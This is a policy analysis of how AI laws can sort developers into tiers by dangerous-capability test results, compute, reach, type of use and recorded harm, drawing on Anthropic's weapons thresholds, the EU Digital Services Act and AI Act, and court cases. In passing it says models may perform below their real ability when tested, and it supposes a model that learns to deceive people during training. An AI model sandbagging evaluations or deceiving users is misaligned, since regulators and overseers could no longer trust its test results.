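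The drafter must then set a passing score. If it is 20 servers out of 40, luck will decide some cases, because a model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would score between 14 and 26 (35% to 65%) about 96% of the time. With 400 servers, that range would narrow to 45% to 55%, but someone would have to build 360 more servers. The drafter also needs a reason for choosing half. A criminal needs to break into only one hospital, so a much lower score might already be alarming.

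Finally, the law has to specify who runs the test and when. The developer can start soonest and has full access to the model, but it benefits from a low score. An outside laboratory or a government agency has less reason to be lenient, but it needs access, equipment and time. Testing should come before release, and ideally before the developer's own staff use the model widely. It should be repeated after major changes, because new tools or further training can give a model new abilities.

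### Why testing a model is harder than testing a toy

The California report's example of a threshold on the product itself is the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. This limit is much easier to apply. A 50-gram plastic wheel can contain at most 5 milligrams of lead. The manufacturer must have the product tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts, and the commission publishes the test methods.

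Lead limits for toys use a proxy for harm, just as benchmark tests do. The harm depends on how much lead a child swallows, and some toys never go near a mouth. So relying on a proxy is not a reason to reject testing AI models.

Two competent chemists who test the same wheel should get nearly the same answer, and a third will not find ten times as much lead by working more cleverly. A test of an AI model, by contrast, gives something closer to a lower limit on what the model can do with a given amount of effort. A more skilled tester may get the same model to do more next month. Doctors have also studied for decades how lead harms children, whereas nobody has comparable evidence on how many hospital attacks to expect from a model that scores 20 out of 40.

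Legislators can copy the institutions used in chemical testing more easily than they can match its precision. A public test method, a list of approved laboratories and a rule that manufacturers cannot certify themselves would all help with AI, even if the results remained less exact.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Some AI companies already sort their own models by ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

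| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filter dangerous requests and answers, give vetted users exemptions, search for ways around the filters, and protect the weights from theft |
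| CB-2: new weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them |

The definitions are quite detailed. The well-funded team in CB-2 has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but it lacks a kind of expert of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. However, Anthropic does not specify which tests or scores would show that a model had crossed either threshold, and says it cannot yet give that much detail in advance.

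Anthropic's decisions in 2026 have therefore depended on judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had described its judgement about Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain.

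In November the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the release, quotes the results of an exercise in which 32 participants had 16 hours to use the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, and 27 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

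The second model would have scored much higher than the first under a legal threshold based on time saved, but it would still have been rated far from dangerous under one based on feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants the company to say what result would have led to the opposite one. He also doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. A court reviewing a similar decision by a regulator would probably also ask what result would have changed it.

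*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic relied mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement or produce expert-level ideas. Such exercises probably reflect the real danger better than automated question sets do, but they are slow, expensive and hard for others to repeat, so the reviewers call for more third-party evaluations.

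### When a company can rewrite its own threshold

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026 and says the revision tracks the relevant danger more closely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that it made the threshold strictly harder to cross. The old wording covered models that could significantly help people trying to make such weapons, while the new wording covers only models that can stand in for world-leading specialists.

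The change may have affected how a model was classified almost immediately. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it placed the model below CB-2 but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the old threshold, so the model might have crossed it.

Anthropic may still be right that the new definition describes the danger better, and it is free to make that change in a voluntary policy. But a law should not let a regulated company redefine a tier shortly before one of its models might enter it.

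OpenAI has a similar system. In July 2025, its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat its new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. Both companies speak of *treating* a model as above a threshold, which does not require them to prove that it is. When it overhauled its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it took this approach because the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It applied the safeguards as a precaution.

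A company can take precautions on weak evidence because it bears the burden itself, but a regulator that imposes the same precautions usually has to justify them. Being unable to rule out a risk is enough justification only if the legislature has written that standard into the law.

### Testing the model or the product

Drafters also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved for work in those fields. Testing the underlying model would put both products in the same tier, while testing the finished products might put them in different tiers.

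The underlying model is a better basis for a tier than the product with its safeguards, because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filters. Safeguards also change more often than models do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests which of 542 biology prompts models refuse. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Those figures measure refusals, not ability, but if tiers were based on the product, a change that large could move it to a different tier without any new training.

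Tests of the finished product are still useful for deciding whether a developer has met its duties. A law could put Fable and Mythos in the same upper tier because of what the model can do, and then accept filters as the safeguard for one and customer vetting for the other.

### US government review before release

The US government has already stopped some models from reaching the public, but the standard it applies is unclear. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In one case, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were suspended on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind. Export controls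 restrict who may receive a technology, so the directive does not show that either model had failed a test.

If ARI's description is right, developers face the strictest consequence, a blocked release, without knowing which abilities lead to it. They therefore cannot test for those abilities in advance, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

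Officials do have a good reason to keep the exact tasks secret, since developers could train models on them and attackers might learn something from them. But this doesn't justify hiding the standard itself. Officials could publish the abilities they test for, the effort they allow and the score that matters, just as governments publish what a driving test covers without announcing the route.

### How much legal weight the tests can bear

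In 2023 Bommasani, who had helped design a well-known benchmark, called evaluations promising but not ready. Developers and governments have run many more since then, but the results are still hard to use in law.

A single test score hides how consistent a model is. A model might answer 97% of a test's questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly every time when the questions are repeated and reworded. A benchmark that reports only the first figure gives little information about what the model can do reliably, as opposed to at its best.

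Whether a law should measure a model's ceiling or its consistency depends on the danger. A criminal attacking a server can see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't, so the ceiling matters. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not discover a mistake for weeks, and a model that is wrong one time in seven could ruin a long procedure, so consistency matters much more. A law that used the same scoring rule for both dangers would misjudge at least one of them.

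A second difficulty is that a model that does well on a test may not give people real help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This seriously challenges any tier that relies on written biology questions alone, since by then Anthropic's models were passing most such tests.

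But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models were harmless, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. If 20% of people succeeded without help and 35% with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss that difference nearly half the time. The results were also published in February 2026, for models that dated from mid-2025. Anthropic complained of the same delay that month, saying that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish. A regulator that waited for this kind of evidence would always be classifying older models.

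Models may also perform below their real ability when someone is testing them.

Outside testers could make the results more credible, but they now often work under tight limits. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release. It looked only at whether the model might speed up AI research, not at weapons, and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit the text of the summary, although METR approved the final version. This arrangement can produce useful information, but it differs greatly from having an approved laboratory test a toy by a public method and report whether it passes.

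Most of these tests have no standard method yet. Commenters on a draft of the California report cited a lack of evaluation standards, an immature market for outside testing and difficulty getting access to models. ARI thinks there is still no healthy market of independent testers in 2026, so it proposes that the government do the testing first.

### Fixed test rules or broad principles

Legislators could respond by writing a detailed test into the law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular test protocol, with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage companies to satisfy the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. The paper recommends starting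 mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators build expertise.

Their reasoning rests on several assumptions, including that risks are poorly understood, that developers know most about how to reduce them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. These assumptions still seem right for dangerous-ability tests, but the argument applies more easily to duties than to triggers. A developer can tolerate some doubt about how thorough its testing must be if it can discuss the matter with a supervisor, but doubt about whether the law applies at all is much harder to tolerate.

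This suggests giving test results a smaller role at first. Compute would be the first filter for who must test, and a supervisor would use the results, under broad principles, to decide which models need closer examination or stronger safeguards. As particular tests become reliable, legislators could turn them into fixed triggers. Tests of hacking ability may become reliable first, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded, while biology tests often need laboratories and expert graders.

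### When results arrive too late

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that dangerous abilities are hardest to measure during training, and they think it may sometimes be impossible, even in principle, to say what a partly trained model can do. If so, a law triggered by test results would not yet apply if someone sabotaged the training or stole the weights partway through.

Testing during training solves part of this. Developers already save copies of a model as it trains and could run a quick set of tests on each one. A rising score would be a warning even if the exact level was uncertain. But a quick test can miss an ability that appears only after later training or with better tools, so a low score halfway through is weak evidence of safety.

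Protecting the weights and vetting staff should start when the developer plans a large training run, which is too early for test results to trigger these duties. Compute or spending can trigger them instead. Test results can then determine later permissions, such as whether the developer may use the model internally, offer it to the public or publish the weights. ARI warns that models in internal use can cross dangerous thresholds before any customer sees them, so at least some of this testing should happen before the developer's staff use the model widely.

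### The incentive not to test

Their other objection is that developers gain by not looking for dangers. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million, the safeguards for the upper tier cost $30 million, and a developer sees a 30% chance that its model belongs there. If only a bad result triggers the upper tier, testing has an expected cost of $1 million plus 30% of $30 million, or $10 million, while not testing costs nothing. The objection is especially serious because Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to keep relying on developers for this information, even if independent testing expands far beyond its present capacity.

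A legislature can reverse the incentive by placing untested models in the upper tier. In the same example, refusing to test would cost the developer the full $30 million, while testing would still have an expected cost of $10 million. The rule would need an initial filter so that it didn't cover every student project. Developers of the remaining models would have to show that a model belonged in the lower tier. The EU already allows developers to make that case for models above its compute threshold.

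This removes the reward for not testing, but a developer can still gain by testing badly. The developer in the example saves $30 million if its testers stop after one attempt at each server and never make the tenth. A regulator therefore has to set a minimum testing effort, inspect the full records and sometimes have another team repeat the tests. It should also penalise a developer that hides a bad result much more heavily than one that reports it.

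Legislators can also reward good testing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers who test a product sufficiently before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some incident-reporting duties. This would be reasonable for minor incidents but not for serious ones, which are the best evidence that a test missed something.

### A capability definition kept by a US agency

If tests change too quickly for a statute, Congress could ask an agency to maintain the definition. Maldonado proposes giving this task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI would consult with companies to define frontier models by the abilities that matter for the risks the law addresses, with a process for updating the definition regularly.

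ARI wants a similar definition, but its blueprint would start with thresholds for compute and training costs. The regulator would adopt a "workable capabilities-based definition" later, with technical help from CAISI. This order is safer because a law that depended on an unwritten definition would cover no one until the regulator finished writing the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan also wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a property of models that worked better than compute as a trigger.

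The agency would also have to choose between a relative definition and an absolute one. Maldonado cites the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, as a good example of a category that changes with the technology. That approach suits a law meant to study new risks at the frontier, but it works badly for weapons. If a model can help a novice make a known weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when it may no longer count as a frontier model because twenty others are better. For such dangers, CAISI would need a fixed threshold for each ability, and should lower it only if society became more vulnerable or raise it only if defences improved.

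An agency would take longer than a company to change a threshold, and would normally have to explain the change in public. But it would depend heavily on the companies for technical knowledge and would need money and staff. Bommasani described the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, as habitually short of resources.

He also recommended checking any proposed tiers against existing models. CAISI could do this by having two teams test the same models separately before any duty depended on its definition. If the teams disagreed about which tier many of the models belonged in, Congress would know the definition was not ready.

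## Tiers based on how a model is used and what effects it has

Test results can show what a model is able to do, but not how many people use it or what they use it for. A law can measure a model's use and effects in three ways. Reach is the number of people who use a model, or the number of products that depend on it. Type of use is the activity the model is used for, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan or advising patients. Recorded harm is damage that has already happened and been documented.

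Ranking products by reach, type of use or recorded harm can give very different results. Imagine a recipe assistant with 50 million users, a hiring tool that 300 employers use to screen applicants, and an image app with 200,000 users and 500 complaints about fake nude pictures. The recipe assistant would come first on reach, the hiring tool on type of use, and the image app on recorded harm.

### Why Bommasani preferred impact

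Bommasani favoured downstream impact over every other basis. He reasoned that governments should scrutinise a model because of its effects on society, so a law should measure those effects as directly as possible. The EU AI Act also grew out of product safety law, which focuses on how products affect the public. Unlike a compute threshold, a measure of impact treats an image generator and a language model alike if they have the same number of users.

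The argument is convincing for harms that grow with adoption, such as biased hiring or a fault in a model that thousands of businesses rely on. It is weaker for dangers that a single user can create. Tiers based on reach could place Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use, below a popular homework app, and a model that its developer uses only internally has no outside users to count.

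Bommasani thought the main weakness was measurement. The public mostly reaches foundation models through other companies' products, so nobody can count a model's users directly. He suggested counting the applications that depend on a model, or adding up their users. Adding up users would give someone practising Spanish on Duolingo the same weight as someone using a Morgan Stanley financial service. Both products relied on GPT-4.

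Stanford CRFM, the research centre where he worked, followed his essay with a proposal for the EU that listed seven possible measures. The table shows who could know each one.

| Measure | Who could know it |
|---|---|
| Customers paying for the model | The developer |
| Applications built on it | The developer and its distributors together, or a regulator that surveys the market |
| High-risk applications built on it | Anyone, from a public register of high-risk systems |
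| Users of all those applications | The developer and its distributors together, or a regulator that surveys the market |
| Users of the high-risk applications | A regulator, if the register also recorded user numbers |
| Number of high-risk fields in which people use it | Anyone, from the register |
| Queries sent to the model | The developer and its distributors together, or a regulator that surveys the market |

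The easiest figure to obtain, the number of paying customers, is also one of the least useful. A free open-weight model may have none.

### A register of which products use which model

The register in the table comes from a 2023 proposal by the European Parliament, which wanted providers to list high-risk AI systems and foundation models in a public database. Bommasani proposed also requiring anyone registering a high-risk system to name the foundation models it depends on. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to state which model did the ranking. Officials could then base a model's tier on how many high-risk systems used it, or on how many fields those systems covered.

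This would work for open-weight models too, because the information would come from the companies that use them. Stanford CRFM compared it to scientific citation. Researchers cannot see who reads their published papers, but later papers cite them, and services such as Google Scholar count the citations.

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not include Bommasani's extra requirement. *Annex VIII* requires providers of high-risk systems to register the system's trade name, its purpose and a short description of its data and logic, as well as their own contact details, but not the underlying model. Their technical documentation must describe any pre-trained systems they used, and regulators can request it. The information will therefore exist for many products, but in separate files that the public cannot search.

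Adding the missing line would take providers very little effort, since they already have to record that information. The register would still omit products outside the high-risk categories, as Bommasani acknowledged. It would also need frequent updates, because a company can switch its product from one model to another in an afternoon.

### How the Digital Services Act counts users

Bommasani based his way of measuring reach on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Online platforms and search engines that meet this threshold must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay the European Commission an annual fee. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital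 Services Act*).

Companies count their own users and must publish the average number at least every six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a non-binding guide, explains whom to include. On a shopping platform, anyone who scrolls past a listing counts, even if they don't log in or buy anything. Sellers and advertisers count too. On a search engine, a person counts only if they submit a query and see the results.

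Companies should count a person only once, even if that person uses both a phone and a laptop. But the guide adds that the DSA does not permit companies to track people to avoid double counting, so someone who uses both devices without logging in may well be counted twice. Companies may leave out bots that they have the technical means to identify.

Such details matter near the threshold. The Commission designated the gaming service Roblox as a very large platform in August 2026. Roblox had reported roughly 46.6 million users, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. If 4% of those had been bots that Roblox could identify and exclude, its total would have fallen to about 44.7 million, below the threshold.

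### Court cases over the count

The clothing retailer Zalando went to court over a much larger discrepancy in user counts. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the part with outside sellers is legally a platform. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando estimated about 30 million based on the outside sellers' share of sales.

The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from outside sellers, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. For some products, the page looked identical whoever the seller was. Courthouse News reported that Zalando criticised the lack of a clear way to count active users. Zalando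 has appealed.

The ruling gives companies a reason to keep good records, since a company that cannot separate its users may have to count them all, which can greatly overstate its reach. Amazon lost a similar case and has appealed too. Peers reports that the General Court rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026, although the Commission had already withdrawn that site's designation.

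The Commission was less successful when it counted users itself. Its supervisory fee depends partly on each service's number of users. According to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission estimated those numbers for 2023 with data from two analytics companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees and won. The judges found that the counting method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, rather than in the fee decisions. The judges left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

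An AI regulator that estimated a model's users from outside data could lose for the same reason. The drafter should put the counting method in the law, or state who may set it and by what procedure.

### The designation of ChatGPT

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to enter the DSA's top tier. The user count covers only its search feature. That feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months, Search Engine Land reported. In October 2025 OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called designation hypothetical, because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service.

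The Commission took another ten months to decide. A spokesman said it would assess language models case by case, according to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*, so passing 45 million users would not be enough on its own. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The designated services have four months to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By the end of September, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* put the six-month average at 185.6 million users, over four times the threshold.

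The delay came mostly from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was, since OpenAI's published figures were far above the threshold throughout. A law written for AI could avoid that problem by naming AI assistants as a category, but it would still have to define which of their users count.

ChatGPT often answers from what the model learned in training, without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that people who use search are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue for counting all users, because ChatGPT determines automatically when to search. They cite an estimate that 46% of prompts lead to a search.

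They have a good point about risk, since someone who gets dangerous medical advice is no better off because the model produced it from memory. But the DSA defines a search user as someone who sees indexed information, and stretching that definition to cover a model's memory would risk another court case. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a more modest route. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and the ordinary chat function might qualify as one of those.

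### Users who reach a model through other products

ChatGPT is an easy case because OpenAI runs both the model and the product. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* explains that the designation applies to ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Act regulates the models behind it. OpenAI's published user count therefore excludes anyone who uses the same models through a bank's help desk or a language app.

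Adding up those people would be difficult even if every company cooperated. Suppose three apps use one model and each has 20 million users in the EU. The model has 20 million users if the same people use all three apps, and 60 million if nobody uses more than one. The total could therefore be above or below a threshold of 45 million, and the companies could find the true figure only by matching their customer records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

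The law could count users of each product separately and accept some double counting. It would then need a rule for products in which AI plays a small part. If a bank's app has 12 million users and one million of them have opened its AI assistant, the Zalando approach would count one million if the bank could identify those users and 12 million if it couldn't. The legal status of the model's developer would therefore depend on the bank's record-keeping. Counting dependent products or business customers is simpler, as the EU AI Act does with its criterion of 10,000 business users.

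Developers that sell access to their models know more about usage than they publish. Major developers averaged 15% for openness about downstream impact in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard produced by university researchers. In the 2025 edition, the researchers again found that usage and impact were among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because many of the questions changed.

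### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

A law can set tiers by type of use without counting users. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The list doesn't cover a chatbot that helps people write emails, but it does cover the same model when a company sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants can also take on a provider's duties.

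Those duties include managing risks, checking the quality of data and making sure that people can oversee the system. They do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply to the listed fields from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products that have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028. There is therefore no record of how well the EU's main use-based tier works.

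One practical advantage of basing tiers on type of use rather than reach is that a company knows early what it is buying a system for. An employer can tell whether its hiring software falls into the upper tier before anyone applies, though the developer of the underlying model may never know which tier the software is in.

### Texas HB 1709 and the case against regulating use

Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules can burden far more people than rules for developers do. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments. This requirement would have applied to any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance or healthcare, or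 to opportunities such as a job.

The problem was the bill's definition of "decision", which included smaller choices leading to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a small business that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might have to write an impact assessment for posting it. The same could apply to an employer that used a language model to draft the job description. They also say the bill exempted small businesses, so the example would only apply to a somewhat larger company, but their point about the definition is still valid.

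Ball and Ramakrishnan expect use-based rules to cause problems beyond the paperwork. Companies might avoid AI because they couldn't answer technical questions about it, or senior managers might take over every decision about where to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain most from general-purpose technologies when many people experiment with them. Legislators also have to predict which uses will matter, and a rule based on how businesses work today may accidentally forbid a better way of working.

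Their other objection is that rules on use miss dangers that form during training. If a model learns to deceive people, a company that later buys access to it will usually be unable to detect or correct this, and might itself be the victim. Requiring a dentist's office, for example, to assess whether its scheduling assistant is deceptive would therefore achieve very little.

### The case for regulating use

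The objection about training is correct, and it rules out type of use as the only basis for a frontier AI law. The objection about burden depends more on how legislators write the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that impact assessments could be reasonable when insurers use AI to decide health claims or banks use it to decide loan applications.

The EU's version is narrower. A system in one of the listed fields can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess, unless it profiles people. Software that helps an employer tidy up a job description would probably be exempt. But the Act lists systems that target job advertisements, which is sensible because a woman who never sees an advertisement cannot apply for the job or know that an algorithm showed it mostly to men.

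The cost of regulating by use also depends on who has to assess the system. Suppose 10,000 employers use 40 hiring products between them. If each employer had to write a $5,000 assessment, the total would be $50 million. Requiring a more thorough $100,000 assessment from each supplier would cost $4 million in total, and suppliers know more about the software. The AI Act puts most of its duties on suppliers, but employers still have some, such as following the instructions and assigning someone to oversee the system.

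The best reason to regulate use is that some harms depend on facts that arise only when a model is used. A developer can test whether its model tends to favour certain names, but only an employer that uses the model to rank applicants knows what data it entered, whether staff questioned the rankings and whom it hired. A model that is harmless when it suggests interview questions may be unfair when it rejects applicants automatically, and no threshold based on the developer or the model can distinguish these two uses.

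Rules on use also last longer than most thresholds. Better training methods can make a compute threshold obsolete within a few years, but being unfairly rejected for a job is just as harmful whichever model causes it. Rules on use also cover old, simple software that frontier laws would not. They still work when the developer is abroad or has published the weights, because the regulator can act against the employer or bank using the model.

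Some uses are harmful enough to ban. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, describes an EU ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban applies regardless of a system's size, so it covers the many image generators that use too little compute to cross any threshold in current law.

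### An open-weight model with a million downloads

Tracking use is hardest when anyone can download the model. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights, and the hosting site counts one million downloads in three months. Automated systems that fetch a fresh copy every time they restart account for 700,000 of them, and most of the rest came from people who tried the model once. But one copy went to a company that built it into an app with 30 million users.

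The laboratory can see how many times the model has been downloaded, but very little about how people use it. It may learn about some uses from bug reports, research papers and companies that credit the model publicly. If it runs a hosted version, it also knows how many people use that. It cannot tell from the million downloads that the app exists.

The hosting site has more information. Its records may show which accounts and network addresses downloaded the files and how often, so it can estimate how many downloads were automatic. It can also see modified versions uploaded to the site, at least when the uploader names the original. But it can't track the files once someone copies them to another server, so it can't distinguish the company with 30 million users from any other visitor who downloaded the model once.

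A regulator can order the hosting site to hand over its records and ask companies in its own country which models they use. If the public register named the underlying models, as Bommasani proposed, the regulator could see, for example, that 14 hiring products and three credit-scoring products depended on this model. The popular app would not appear in the register unless it fell into a high-risk category, so the regulator would need a separate rule for products with very many users.

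None of them can see what a person does with a copy on a home computer. Legislators can tolerate this gap if they worry about unfair loans or a fault that spreads through many businesses, because the companies involved can report what they use. If they worry about someone using the model to design a weapon, they can learn almost nothing about the risk from the million downloads and have to rely on testing the model before its release.

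### Recorded harm as a trigger

A legislature could also move a model to a higher tier only after reports of harm reached a certain level. This basis needs no proxy for harm, and developers would find it hard to argue that the rules are speculative. It suits frequent, limited harms, such as scams or fake nude pictures, but is unacceptable for a harm that could kill thousands of people the first time it happened.

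Stanford CRFM's proposal would have required incident reports only for models already in its upper tier. That makes sense as an extra duty for widely used models, but a trigger based on harm would also need reports about lower-tier models, because otherwise nobody would know when one should move up.

A count of reports would mostly measure a model's popularity, so a regulator also needs to know the number of users. A model with 200 million users and 400 reports has two reports per million users, while one with 200,000 users and 40 reports has 200 per million and looks far more dangerous. Even the rate can mislead, because a developer with an easy complaints form will receive more reports than one that hides its form. If each report brings a developer closer to stricter duties, the developer has a reason to hide the form. Regulators should therefore accept reports directly from the public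 and investigate before they change a model's tier.

Victims usually know which product harmed them but not which model it uses. Suppose 12 hiring products each receive a few complaints about rejecting older applicants. Each set of complaints looks minor, but a register of which products depend on which models might show that nine of the 12 use the same model. That would give the regulator a good reason to examine the model.

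### What a grace period can repair

Since reach and recorded harm become known only after release, companies need a grace period before the duties start. The DSA gives them four months, which is long enough to hire auditors, write a risk assessment and set up access for researchers. A developer that still runs the model itself can also add filters or restrict a feature in that time.

Users remain exposed until the compliance deadline. For ChatGPT's search feature, that deadline will come more than 14 months after OpenAI published a figure above the threshold. The grace period accounts for only four of those months, so a faster decision would have helped more than a shorter grace period.

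Waiting to see how widely a model is used is less of a problem for later versions of a successful product. OpenAI can expect a new model in ChatGPT to reach a huge audience on its first day. If regulators assign the tier to the product, they can require the developer to test each new model or document its training before adding it. If they assign the tier to the individual model, each new version starts with no users, and a developer could stay in the lower tier by replacing its model every few months.

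The developer of an open-weight model cannot make such a repair, because it cannot change the copies that other people hold. It can publish a safer version and warn users about the old one, but people who prefer the old version can keep using it.

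## Combining several bases in one law

No single basis serves every purpose a legislature might have, so most laws and bills on frontier AI use several tests. How they combine the tests can matter as much as which tests they choose.

A law can apply a duty only to developers that meet both of two tests, as SB 53 does for its upper tier. It can apply the duty to anyone who meets either test. It can use an easily applied test to select cases, then have officials examine each one. Or it can presume that every model above a threshold belongs in the upper tier and let developers argue otherwise, as the EU AI Act does.

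### How each method changes the errors

Suppose a country has 20 AI developers, six of which pose the risk that a new law targets. The legislature doesn't know which six, but it has two imperfect tests. Test A flags ten developers and Test B flags seven, and each test catches five of the six risky ones. Four risky developers and one harmless developer appear on both lists.

| Rule | Developers covered | Risky ones covered | Harmless ones covered | Risky ones missed |
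|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Test B alone | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Both tests required | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Either test sufficient | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A law that covers only developers who meet both tests burdens just one harmless developer, but it misses a third of the risky ones. If meeting either test is enough, the law covers every risky developer, but half of the developers it covers are harmless.

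Covering developers who meet either test works this well only because the two tests miss different developers. If both had missed the same one, adding test A to test B would have covered more harmless companies and no more risky ones. A second test is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. The compute and cost tests in California's vetoed SB 1047 were a poor pair because they would at first have picked out nearly the same models.

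If a law applies only when a developer meets both tests, the developer can evade it by staying below whichever threshold is easier to avoid, whereas it has to stay below both if meeting either test is enough.

Individual review can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose officials examine all 12 developers that either test flags and get one case in six wrong. They would keep five of the six risky developers in the upper tier, along with one of the six harmless ones. Requiring both tests also covers one harmless developer, but only four risky ones. Individual review would take 12 examinations. Reviewing only the developers that test A flags would take two fewer, but officials would then not examine the risky developer that test A missed.

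### What each kind of error costs

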